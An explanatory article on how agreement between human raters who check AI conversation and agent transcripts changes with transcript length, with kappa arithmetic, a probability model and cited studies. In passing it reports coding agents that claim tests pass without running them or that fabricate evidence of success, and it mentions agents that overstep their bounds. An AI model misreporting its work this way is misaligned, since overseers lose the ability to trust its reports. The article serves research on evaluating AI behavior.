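# How agreement between human raters changes as conversation and agent transcripts grow longer

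## What raters agree about, and what makes a transcript long

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same material independently give it the same labels. Linguists, psychologists and doctors have measured it for decades. Developers of AI systems need to measure it too, because much of the evidence on whether a system follows its written rules comes from people who read records of its behavior and mark what went wrong. Those records have grown longer. A chatbot exchange may fill a page, but an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, can leave a log of several hundred entries. Many people reasonably expect raters to agree less as the record gets longer, but that expectation is vague until we specify what the raters are agreeing about and what has become longer.

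Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in an open-source project that requires contributors to run the test suite and report the result before any change goes in. The agent works for 120 steps. It runs the tests at step 40, and they pass, but at step 97 it edits one more file. At step 118 it writes that all tests pass, and then it submits the change. Two people check the log against the rule, and only one records a violation.

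The case is invented, but its elements are common. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues collected failed coding runs that averaged 119.7 steps. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes agents that wrote "all tests pass" with no matching check in the command log.

The log in this case is a transcript, the full written record of a conversation or of an agent's work. A conversation consists of turns, each one message by one party. An agent's transcript, which researchers also call a trace or a trajectory, consists of steps. A step is one recorded entry, which can be a piece of reasoning, a command, or the command's output. The project's rules form a specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, and each rule is a clause. Papers on customer-service agents usually call the specification a policy. A violation is an event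 that breaks a clause. The two people are raters, whom most of the literature calls annotators.

### What a rater judges

Both raters gave a whole-transcript verdict, a single judgment on the entire transcript. Much research on agents collects such verdicts. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, three annotators labeled 200 runs, marking each 1 or 0 on four questions, including whether the agent had followed the user's instruction.

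A rater can also judge one turn or step at a time, and those judgments can differ from the judgment of the whole. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for labeling traces step by step, includes a run in which a team of agents answers a trivia question correctly. Labeled as a whole, the run is a success, but along the way the agents waste eight search cycles, and one of them reasons that a man is a software engineer and then answers "yes" when asked whether he is an actor.

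In localization tasks, the rater names the turn or step at which something went wrong. In some other tasks, raters give a score on a scale, such as grading a summary of a long document from 1 to 5. Two raters who give a 4 and a 5 disagree much less than two who give a 1 and a 5, and yes-or-no verdicts can't show that difference.

High agreement on one of these units is poor evidence of agreement on another. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students read failed agent runs and named both the agent role responsible for the failure and the step that introduced the decisive error. In 310 pairs of readings, the two students named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. Counting steps within five of each other as a match raised step agreement only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of the pairs the two answers were more than 20 steps apart.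 Some of the gap between role and step agreement arises because a run has only a handful of roles but, in this collection, an average of 156 steps, so guessing alone would produce more matches on the role.

Agreement depends on the question raters answer as well as the unit they judge. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people judge the same 120 episodes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. They agreed on 84.2% of episodes when judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, 75.0% when judging whether it had been right to change the customer's data or leave it unchanged, and 65.0% when judging whether it had complied with the policy. Agreement was lowest on policy compliance, the question closest to checking a specification.

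In *PROBE* (2026), two annotators marked 208 single instances of a policy, taken from 85 episodes, as violations or not based on the policy's text, and disagreed on one. Rating a smaller unit than Im's episodes may well have helped, but both annotators co-wrote the paper and the exercise covered only four policies, so the contrast is only weak evidence that it did.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The percentages so far are raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why researchers should not compare such percentages across studies. Two people who choose labels at random will match on half of the items if there are two labels, and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is also higher when one label is much more common than the rest.

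Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed (raw) agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at the rates that rater actually used. The numerator is how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

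Suppose two raters each check 100 transcripts and each flag half of them:

| | Rater B: violation | Rater B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater A: no violation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They give the same label to 40 + 40 = 80 transcripts, so $A_o$ is 0.80. By chance, they would both flag 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the transcripts and both clear another 0.25, so $A_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

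Artstein and Poesio give an example with less even labels, in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information and agree on 70. One coder calls 30% of the utterances statements and the other 40%, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and kappa is about 0.35. If both coders had used the two labels equally often, the same raw agreement of 0.70 would have given a kappa of 0.40. The difference comes from the uneven labels, and it can grow large when violations are rare. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two annotators agreed on 27 of 30 agent runs but had a kappa of only 0.52.

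Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters by calculating the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains that it allows any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered scales as well as plain categories.

A kappa, like a percentage, should be reported with the unit being judged. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer's screen, annotators marked every item of a grading rubric for each failed run, as well as the step where the trouble began and the step where the agent first recognized its failure. The paper's kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 measure agreement only on whether the agent had completed the whole task, so they don't show how closely two annotators would agree on where the trouble began.

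### Agreement is not correctness

Agreement statistics don't measure whether raters are correct. If the coding agent had never run the tests and both raters had trusted its closing message, both would have wrongly recorded "no violation," and their agreement would have been perfect. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and be objectively mistaken. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) warns that coders who share a wrong interpretation of the rules will also look highly reliable.

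The standard ways of cleaning up labels mostly leave such errors in place. Adjudication is a later review that settles disagreements between independent raters. Im's two annotators met to discuss the 62 episodes on which they had disagreed about something, but a miss they shared would have given them nothing to discuss. A majority vote of three, the method in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, can also discard a correct label, because two raters who overlooked an event will outvote the one who saw it. Zhang and colleagues did the extra work of checking undisputed labels too. After two experts had reviewed the disagreements, a final quality check covered all 1,200 trajectories and removed 60 whose labels were ambiguous, invalid or badly supported.

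Disagreement is in some ways more informative than agreement. Artstein and Poesio reason that when coders are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the coding scheme does not suit the data. When raters check transcripts against a specification, this means that either a rater missed an event or a clause is ambiguous.

A missed event is a violation that a rater did not notice but would accept once shown it. An agent's unsupported claim that "all tests pass" is a likely example, because the rater can only catch it by checking the command log and finding no test run. A rater who doesn't check will see only a confident, plausible closing message.

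Clause ambiguity is wording that lets two raters who have seen the same event reach different verdicts. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found an example in the airline policy of τ²-bench. One clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Another allows cabin changes on every reservation, including basic economy. If an agent upgrades a basic-economy customer to a higher cabin and then changes the flights, one rater can hold that the agent broke no rule because the ticket was no longer basic economy when the flights changed, while another can hold that the upgrade was a way around the ban. Each clause is clear on its own, but the policy leaves open whether an agent may apply them one after the other. Reading the transcript more carefully would not settle the disagreement, because both raters have already seen both actions.

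In the coding case from the beginning, the second rater may have overlooked the edit at step 97, or may have seen it but taken the clause to require a test run at any point before submission, which the agent did perform at step 40. Both explanations fit the two verdicts, so telling them apart takes a further test, such as pointing out step 97 to the rater and asking again.

### What "long" can mean

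Studies of conversation usually count turns, and studies of agents count steps. A step is whatever the logging software stores as one entry. Huang and colleagues built their tool to read six trace formats, each with its own list of step types. One format holds only messages, while another has separate entries for model calls, tool calls and document retrieval. In some multi-agent logs, a single text field contains several cycles of thinking, searching and answering, which the tool can split into separate steps. The same work can therefore count as more or fewer steps depending on how it is logged and parsed.

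Agreement figures also depend on how finely a transcript is divided into steps. In one travel-planning run that Zhang and colleagues discuss, the agent mistakes nightly hotel prices for the price of a two-night stay. The mistake is in a single output that spans steps 73 to 77, so two raters could blame the same output but name different steps and be counted as disagreeing.

Step counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare, as Zhang and colleagues caution. Qi and colleagues' coding runs, which averaged 119.7 steps, were attempts at tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Zhang and colleagues also used failed attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but in a third of these, at least 235 steps came after the decisive error. Their runs came from a team of three agents that diagnosed, acted and checked, so some of the extra length may reflect how the team divided and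 recorded its work.

Length in words or characters better reflects how much a rater has to read. The 120 customer-service transcripts in Im's study ranged from 2,542 to 26,195 characters, with a median of 11,797, or around 2,000 words. The software-repair logs in *LongRCA Bench* ranged from about 117,000 characters to more than 1.2 million. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, the longest would take over thirteen hours to read. Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators machine-written summaries of the activity to help them navigate, but every label had to be based on the original entries. Even within one benchmark, transcripts with the same number of steps can contain different amounts of text. In Im's episodes, the average tool result was 976 characters in the retail domain and 663 in the airline domain, so a retail transcript would be longer than an airline transcript with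 the same number of tool calls.

The last sense of length is the distance between the steps a rater has to connect. Qi and colleagues describe a decision late in a run that conflicts with a constraint stated at the start. A rater judging that decision has to remember the constraint or go back to find it, and 80 uneventful steps make this harder if they fall between the two, but not if they come at the end. Steps at the end can cause a different problem by making an earlier error harder to notice. In *LongRCA Bench*, the decisive errors came a median of 48 steps before the run finished, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed.

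Some clauses require a rater to combine information from many points in a transcript, rather than just two. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with a total spending limit of $200. Each purchase may be acceptable on its own even when the total exceeds the limit, so a rater has to keep a running total from the first purchase to the one that crosses it.

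## What a simple probability model predicts

Two raters can agree less about a long transcript than about a short one even if they check every step with the same care. To see why, suppose a transcript has $n$ steps, and each step is a violation with probability $p$, independently of the others. Both raters read the whole transcript separately. Each has probability $d$ of noticing any given violation, and neither ever flags a step that broke no rule. A rater who notices at least one violation gives the verdict "contains a violation" and otherwise clears the transcript.

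Factory quality control uses nearly the same model. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) assumes that each item has a random number of defects and that two inspectors independently catch each defect with a fixed probability. Its formulas give the average number of defects that both inspectors, only one, or neither will find. A 500-step transcript with a 1% chance of a violation at each step contains five violations on average. If each rater independently notices 70% of violations, then on average both raters find 2.45 of the five, exactly one rater finds 2.1, and neither finds 0.45.

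### Verdicts on longer transcripts

A rater flags a given step with probability $pd$, because the violation has to happen and the rater has to notice it. The probability that one rater clears the whole transcript is therefore

$$C_1 = (1 - pd)^n$$

At least one of the two raters notices a given violation with probability $1-(1-d)^2$, or $2d - d^2$, so the probability that both clear the transcript is

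$$C_2 = \left(1 - p(2d - d^2)\right)^n$$

The raters disagree when one clears the transcript and the other flags it. This happens with probability $C_1 - C_2$ each way round. Raw agreement is what remains, and putting the same quantities into Cohen's formula gives kappa:

$$A_o = 1 - 2(C_1 - C_2) \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{C_2 - C_1^2}{C_1(1 - C_1)}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $d = 0.7$, the results are:

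| Steps | Transcripts with a violation | Transcripts each rater flags | Raw agreement on the verdict | Kappa for the verdict | Both raters list exactly the same violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 99.6% | 0.70 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 96.1% | 0.69 | 95.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.5% | 81.1% | 0.62 | 65.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.33 | 12.2% |

As transcripts grow longer, raw agreement falls to a low of just under 81% at around 124 steps, then recovers. At 10 steps the raters usually agree because there are usually no violations to find. At 500 steps there are about five violations, and a rater needs to notice only one of them to reach the right verdict. A study that compared only 10-step and 500-step transcripts would find the same raw agreement at both lengths, but half the kappa at 500 steps.

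Kappa keeps falling because raters flag almost every long transcript, which leaves few cleared transcripts on which they could agree. Out of 1,000 transcripts of 500 steps, each rater clears about 30, but both clear only 10 of the same ones. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a medical example of the same effect. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, with 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no," and their kappa was 0.18. When the 53 agreements were instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no," kappa rose to 0.77.

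None of this involves any change in the raters. For single steps, kappa works out as

$$\kappa_{\text{step}} = \frac{d(1-p)}{1 - pd}$$

which is 0.70 here and does not depend on $n$. The fall from 0.70 to 0.33 comes entirely from turning many step judgments into one verdict. A falling kappa on whole-transcript verdicts is therefore weak evidence that long transcripts tire or confuse people, unless kappa for single steps falls too.

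The last column of the table, $(1 - 2pd(1-d))^n$, falls as the number of steps grows, because each extra step is another chance for the two lists to differ. At 500 steps the raters agree on 96% of verdicts but produce the same list of violations only 12% of the time. Hospital record reviews show a gap in the same direction. In Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues' *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool* (2014), nurses searched children's records for 88 "triggers," signs that treatment might have caused harm, and a second nurse reread every tenth record. The nurses agreed 75.0% of the time on whether a record contained at least one potential case of harm, but only 46.1% of the time on exactly which triggers it contained. Some of their disagreement may have come from the definitions, since the nurses reported trouble applying a few of them, including the one for pain.

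### When attention falls with length

Raters may also pay less attention to each step when there are more steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this idea to laboratory studies from 1948 onward, in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they had been watching. Time limits can also reduce the attention each step gets. According to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, which gives reporting guidelines for hospital record reviews, a widely used method recommends stopping a review after 20 minutes. One study that followed this method applied the limit regardless of how long the patient had stayed.

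When every transcript in a set contains exactly one violation, the raters agree if both notice it or both miss it, so raw agreement is $d^2 + (1-d)^2$. The last two columns are for a set in which half the transcripts contain one violation and half contain none.

| Chance of noticing the violation, $d$ | Both notice | Neither notices | Raw agreement, one violation in each | Raw agreement, half clean | Kappa, half clean |
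|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Raters who notice a fifth of the violations agree more often than raters who notice 70% of them, because they usually both miss the same event. Raw agreement therefore doesn't show how many violations raters miss. Kappa falls steadily in the half-clean set, but it would be zero at every value of $d$ in the set where every transcript has a violation. That set has no clean transcripts to distinguish from the others, so independent raters match only as often as chance predicts.

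In the original model, a fixed time limit greatly reduces agreement on long transcripts. Suppose raters notice 70% of violations in a 100-step transcript but get no extra time for a 500-step one, so $d$ falls to 0.14. Raw agreement at 500 steps is then 55%, compared with 96% if $d$ had stayed at 0.7, and kappa is 0.10 instead of 0.33. Each rater flags only 50% of the 500-step transcripts, although nearly all of them contain a violation. That is about the same share as at 100 steps, whereas with constant attention it would have risen to 97%. A flag rate that stops rising with length therefore suggests that raters are missing a larger share of violations, although it could also mean that longer transcripts have fewer violations per step.

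Data on code review give a rough idea of how quickly attention might decline. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Each additional file in a request cut the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. If the odds of noticing a violation fell at the same rate, ten more files would lower $d$ from 0.7 to about 0.48. But a file may get no comments because nothing is wrong with it, so the figure is only loosely related to detection.

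### When raters read a clause differently

Now suppose both raters notice everything but interpret a clause differently, as they might with the airline policy's rules on basic-economy tickets. Each rater applies one interpretation throughout. The strict rater counts a borderline act as a violation, while the lenient rater does not.

If each step is a borderline act with probability $q$ and nothing else causes disagreement, the two raters disagree about every transcript that contains at least one such act, which is a share $1-(1-q)^n$ of $n$-step transcripts. With $q = 0.01$, they disagree about 10% of 10-step transcripts, 63% of 100-step transcripts and 99% of 500-step transcripts. Disagreement is lower on average when raters are drawn at random from a larger pool, because some pairs will share a reading. If half the pool is strict, average raw agreement falls toward 50% as transcripts grow.

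Disagreement caused by independent misses falls quickly when a violation recurs, because each repetition gives a rater who missed it another chance to notice. If a clear violation occurs once, two raters who each notice 70% of violations give different verdicts 42% of the time. They differ about 5% of the time if it occurs three times, and 0.5% if it occurs five times. Repetition doesn't reduce disagreement between raters who read the clause differently, since the lenient rater clears every occurrence for the same reason.

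A single verdict on the whole specification can hide a disagreement of this kind. Suppose clear violations also occur at 1% of steps and both raters see all of them. The strict and lenient raters then disagree about 9% of 10-step transcripts, 23% of 100-step transcripts and less than 1% of 500-step transcripts. Nearly every long transcript contains a clear violation, so their verdicts match even though they still disagree about every borderline act. Separate verdicts for each clause would reveal the disagreement.

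The model assumes that each rater interprets the clause the same way throughout. If a rater is unsure what it means and decides anew for each act, much of the resulting disagreement will average out, as it does with misses.

### How the two causes should differ in data

The model implies several differences that a study could look for:

| | One rater missed the event | The raters read the clause differently |
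|---|---|---|
| Both raters look at the event together | They agree | They still disagree |
| The same rater rereads the transcript later | The verdict may change | The verdict stays the same |
| The act recurs in the transcript | Disagreement becomes less likely | Disagreement remains |
| The rater who flags more often | Either one, if they are equally careful | The stricter one |

Researchers have developed the rereading comparison most formally. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates stable differences in how people interpret an item from momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue or distraction. Repeated labels make this possible because a stable interpretation produces the same label both times, while a lapse often does not.

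*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) found both patterns in the same hospital records. Reviewers re-examined the records of fifty patients who had died. On whether treatment had harmed the patient, kappa between the first and second assessments was 0.64 overall and 0.61 when the same reviewer did both. Agreement was no higher with the same reviewer, which fits lapses better than personal standards. On whether the harm had been preventable, kappa was 0.32 overall but 0.64 for the same reviewer, which is consistent with each reviewer applying a stable standard that differed from other reviewers' standards.

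The split is not always between seeing an event and judging it. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team reassessed 25 patients after a year and had a kappa of 0.74 with its own earlier answers on whether any drug had caused harm. The kappa between different raters on that question was only 0.24, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Deciding that a drug caused a symptom takes judgment, so the teams may have used different standards. One team may also have been consistently more thorough. Rereading can't distinguish a thorough rater from a strict one, so telling them apart requires the test in the first row, in which both raters are shown the event.

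### How well the independence assumptions hold

The model assumes that a violation is equally easy to notice wherever it falls. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment that tested this with 106 people reviewing code. The researchers planted two unrelated bugs and randomly assigned which one appeared in the first file and which in the last. When an unhandled corner case was in the first file, 34 of 56 reviewers found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, 26 of 50 found it in the first file and 24 of 56 in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. Position therefore affected detection of at least one of the bugs.

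The same experiment gives some support to another assumption, that a rater who notices one violation is no more or less likely to notice the next. If the two detections were independent within each group, about 24 reviewers should have found both bugs, and 26 did. With only two bugs per reviewer, this comparison would not reveal modest differences in skill between reviewers.

The assumption that raters miss events independently is less secure, because some events are hard for everyone. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that this assumption often fails for labeling errors for the same reason. Chew and colleagues analyzed 500 sentence pairs, for which four people each judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Departures from the consensus label varied more between sentence pairs than between labelers. If the same is true of transcripts, raters will tend to miss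 the same violations, and their agreement will make them look more thorough than they are.

Software engineers face this problem when they estimate how many bugs their inspectors missed. They use capture-recapture, a method borrowed from counting wild animals, which infers the total from how much two inspectors' findings overlap. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* lists a basic version with one detection probability for all defects and inspectors, and others in which the probability varies. Suppose there are 50 violations and each rater finds 35 of them. If all were equally easy to notice, the raters would share 24.5 findings on average, and the method would correctly estimate $35 \times 35 / 24.5 = 50$. If raters notice half of them 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, each still finds 35, but the overlap rises to about 27.6 and the estimate drops to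 44, mostly because neither rater saw some of the hard cases. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, reports the same kind of underestimate in practice.

Violations are unlikely to be spread evenly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made the decisive error by step 7, although the median run lasted 27 steps. In 26% of the runs, the agent went on to commit a further violation by fabricating evidence of success, usually once the failure was beyond recovery.

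Clustering can change the predictions substantially. Suppose the violations in the first table came in bunches of five, at the same average rate. Only 18% of 100-step transcripts would then contain any. A rater would miss all five violations in a bunch just 0.2% of the time, and raw agreement would be 99.9% instead of 81%. The miss rate and the agreement figure both assume that the rater has an independent chance of catching each violation. If a rater who misses one violation in a bunch also misses the other four, raw agreement would be about 93%.

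The probability of a violation may also depend on the length of the task. Like the model with constant $p$, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested one part of this idea by giving two models the same task in a shorter and a longer version. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task had twice as many steps. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect. If rule-following suffers in the same way, a 500-step transcript will contain more than five times as many violations as a 100-step one.

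Finally, $d$ may depend on $p$. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* reviews experiments in which people searching for a target missed it more often when it appeared in 1% of trials than when it appeared in 50%. Raters who read mostly clean transcripts may therefore notice a smaller share of violations than they would in a test set where half the transcripts contain one. A detection rate measured on such a test set would then overestimate the rate in ordinary work.

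## Dialogue studies that compare short and long conversations

The cleanest way to test whether length lowers agreement is to cut one conversation off at several points and ask different people the same question about each piece, so that only the amount of text changes. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) collected ratings this way in *Spot The Bot*, but their aim was to rank chatbots by how long each could pass for human, and agreement was secondary.

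### The same conversations cut at different lengths

Deriu and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and mixed in some conversations between people. Crowdworkers read the opening of a conversation and labeled each speaker "human," "bot" or "unsure." The researchers measured length in exchanges, each consisting of one message from each speaker. Workers saw the first two, three or five exchanges of conversations from the DailyDialog and PersonaChat collections, and the first one, two or three from Empathetic Dialogues, whose conversations are shorter. Two workers rated each excerpt. Different workers rated the shorter and longer excerpts of the same conversation, because someone who had read the shorter one would already have an opinion.

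To measure agreement, the researchers calculated how often, when one worker gave a label, the other gave it too. They published the results for each bot, averaged over all lengths. For the weakest bot, agreement was 85% on "bot" and 29% on "human". They address the effect of length on agreement only in a footnote, where they report, without figures, that agreement at particular lengths and in particular collections did not differ significantly from the overall average.

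The footnote is evidence against a large drop in agreement, but it does not rule out a smaller one. In DailyDialog, workers judged 540 bot speakers at each length, and with samples of that size a gap of about five percentage points in raw agreement could arise by chance. Workers also called the four DailyDialog bots human less often in longer conversations, on average 21% of the time after two or three exchanges and 13% after five. Two workers guessing at those rates would agree on whether a bot was human 67% of the time at the shorter length and 77% at the longer one. If actual agreement stayed level while chance agreement rose by ten points, kappa fell. The label-by-label measure has a similar problem. Without the agreement figures, readers cannot tell whether agreement beyond chance held steady.

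Five exchanges, or ten messages, is also a short conversation. Workers spent an average of 18 to 26 seconds on each piece, depending on the collection, so they had little time to get tired and little to remember. Even the probability model predicted only a small drop in raw agreement over the first ten steps.

Spotting a bot also differs from checking a rule because each further message can provide more evidence that the speaker is a bot, so the right answer becomes more obvious as the conversation goes on. A single broken rule at the third message is no easier to find when fifty more messages follow it.

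In an earlier version of the task, which is in some ways more informative about long transcripts, workers opened the conversation one message at a time and lost points for each one. Some always decided after a single exchange, which made their labels close to random, while others opened the whole conversation before answering. Deriu and colleagues dropped this version and fixed the length of each piece instead. A person checking an agent's log of several hundred steps can also stop early or skim, and two raters who read different amounts can disagree even if they would interpret every event the same way.

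### One message against five to eight turns

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement figures for short and long items. Its benchmark tests whether AI tutors undermine learning, for instance by handing over answers. Some items are a single student message, and others are conversations of five to eight turns in which the student pushes harder and harder. In one conversation about the price of socks, the student begins by asking for an explanation and ends by begging the tutor to solve the problem.

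Three groups of people checked the items. Undergraduates judged whether each one was scientifically sound, realistic and suitably focused. Doctoral students judged whether it really posed the risk that it was supposed to pose, and crowdworkers then answered a simplified version of the same question. Each cell below gives Fleiss' kappa for single-turn items first and multi-turn items second:

| Review stage | Math | Physics | Chemistry |
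|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: is the item sound? | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| Doctoral students: does it pose the risk? | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
| Crowdworkers: does it pose the risk? | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.66 |

Kappa is lower for the longer items in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.06. The paper gives the average gap as 0.05, but the figures in its table average 0.04. The same people rated both formats, so a difference between groups of raters can't explain the lower agreement.

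Hazra and colleagues think the gap probably arises because a longer conversation makes it unclear when the risk emerges, and whether the early turns are ordinary tutoring or already part of the problem. That is plausible for the two stages where the question was about risk, but the gap is about as large among the undergraduates, who were not asked about risk. A simpler explanation that fits all three stages is that a longer item contains more statements that one rater might object to and another might let pass.

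The pattern is less certain than its appearance in all nine comparisons suggests. About 93% of items passed the undergraduates' check, and with labels that uneven, a kappa calculated from 300 items has a standard error of roughly 0.07, which is larger than any gap in the table. The stages also shared items, so the nine comparisons are not independent. The longer items also differ from the short ones in more than length. The researchers made single-turn items by adding a risky request to an existing science problem, but they made the conversations by adapting a technique for gradually steering a model toward bad behavior. The risk in the conversations may therefore have been harder to recognize regardless of their length.

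Undergraduates spent about 2.5 minutes on a single-turn item and 6 minutes on a conversation, so time per turn fell from 150 seconds to between 45 and 72 seconds. They may have paid less attention to each turn, or they may have needed less time, since the turns in the sock conversation are only one to three sentences long.

The difference in agreement between single messages and short conversations is small, if it is real. Average kappa fell by 0.13, about three times that difference, when the question changed and crowdworkers replaced undergraduates as raters.

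### A longer span or a different question?

Research on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, found a far larger difference. Eight people used Alexa to pursue 30 set goals, and two groups of three raters then listened to recordings and scored each turn from 1 to 5. One group scored Alexa's response to the request, while the other scored the quality of the interaction up to that point.

*Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) reports agreement as Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two people rank the same items. It is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Rho was 0.94 for ratings of the response and 0.20 for ratings of the interaction so far. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019)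 describes what appears to be the same user study but reports 0.26 for ratings of the interaction. The gap is large with either figure. Rho overstates agreement in one respect, because two raters can reach a rho of 1 even if one always scores a point lower than the other.

The two groups differed in more than the length of what they judged, so length alone may not explain why raters agreed more about single responses than about longer stretches of conversation. Those scoring a response could take later turns into account, such as a user's complaint or a second attempt at the same request, while those scoring the interaction had to keep a running judgment of everything so far. The raters were also different people, and with only three in a group, one erratic rater can lower the average considerably. Experience may matter too. When three novices scored responses on another 400 turns, rho was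 0.75.

The second group of raters also had to decide what counted as "the interaction." Alexa users switch between music, calendars and the weather, so these raters were told to treat unrelated requests separately and to mark each turn where the user started on a new goal. Their agreement on those marks was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.16.

An example written by the researchers shows how scores could depend on whether a rater treats a request as new. The user asks Alexa for music, then says "Cancel my evening appointment," which Alexa fails to understand. The user tries again with "Cancel my 7pm event if it is raining today." A rater who treats the last request as a second attempt will count the earlier failure against the interaction. Another rater could decide that the condition about rain makes it a new request, and not count the earlier failure.

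This disagreement looks more like clause ambiguity than a missed event. A long session has more places where raters could draw a boundary, so length could make the problem worse, but a clearer definition of a goal could reduce it without shortening the session. Bodigutla and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the variety of topics, because earlier researchers had developed the interaction-so-far rating on single-topic conversations. The published figures pool all turns, so they don't isolate the effect of length, which would require comparing the same rating early and late in a session.

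### Ratings of single responses and whole dialogues

Other studies don't show the same sharp divide between judging a part and judging the whole. For the thesis *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) gathered ratings of 467 dialogues between people and nine automated recommendation systems. The dialogues were short, averaging just under five system responses. At least three crowdworkers scored each response on two aspects and then the whole dialogue on five more. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, which Joko calls CRSArena-Eval, and for an older collection, AB-ReDial, in which raters judged conversations between people on the same seven aspects.

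| Aspect | What the rater judged | CRSArena-Eval | AB-ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | One response | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Interestingness | One response | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Overall impression | Whole dialogue | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Understanding of the request | Whole dialogue | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Task completion | Whole dialogue | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | Whole dialogue | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Arousing new interests | Whole dialogue | 0.23 | 0.25 |

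In CRSArena-Eval, people agreed more about their overall impression of a dialogue than about whether a single response was interesting. Alpha was only 0.29 for the efficiency question, even though it was a yes-or-no question about just the first three interactions. It asked whether the system had suggested something that matched the user's interests, which raters have to guess at even when the passage is short.

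Agreement on the same question can also vary widely between collections. Alpha for overall impression was 0.57 in one and 0.32 in the other. Joko excluded workers who did badly on hidden test items, and the rating interface made workers score every response before they judged the whole dialogue. Scoring every response first may be useful for long transcripts, because raters who have to record something about each turn are less likely to skip one.

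Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, used longer conversations and came closer to separating the effect of the unit being rated from the effect of the type of question. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages, and had a second person rate 100 of them. Some raters scored each whole dialogue from 1 to 5 on qualities such as consistency and relevance. Others gave the same kinds of scores to every chatbot message. In a third set of tasks, raters answered yes-or-no questions about each chatbot message, such as whether it contradicted something the chatbot had said earlier.

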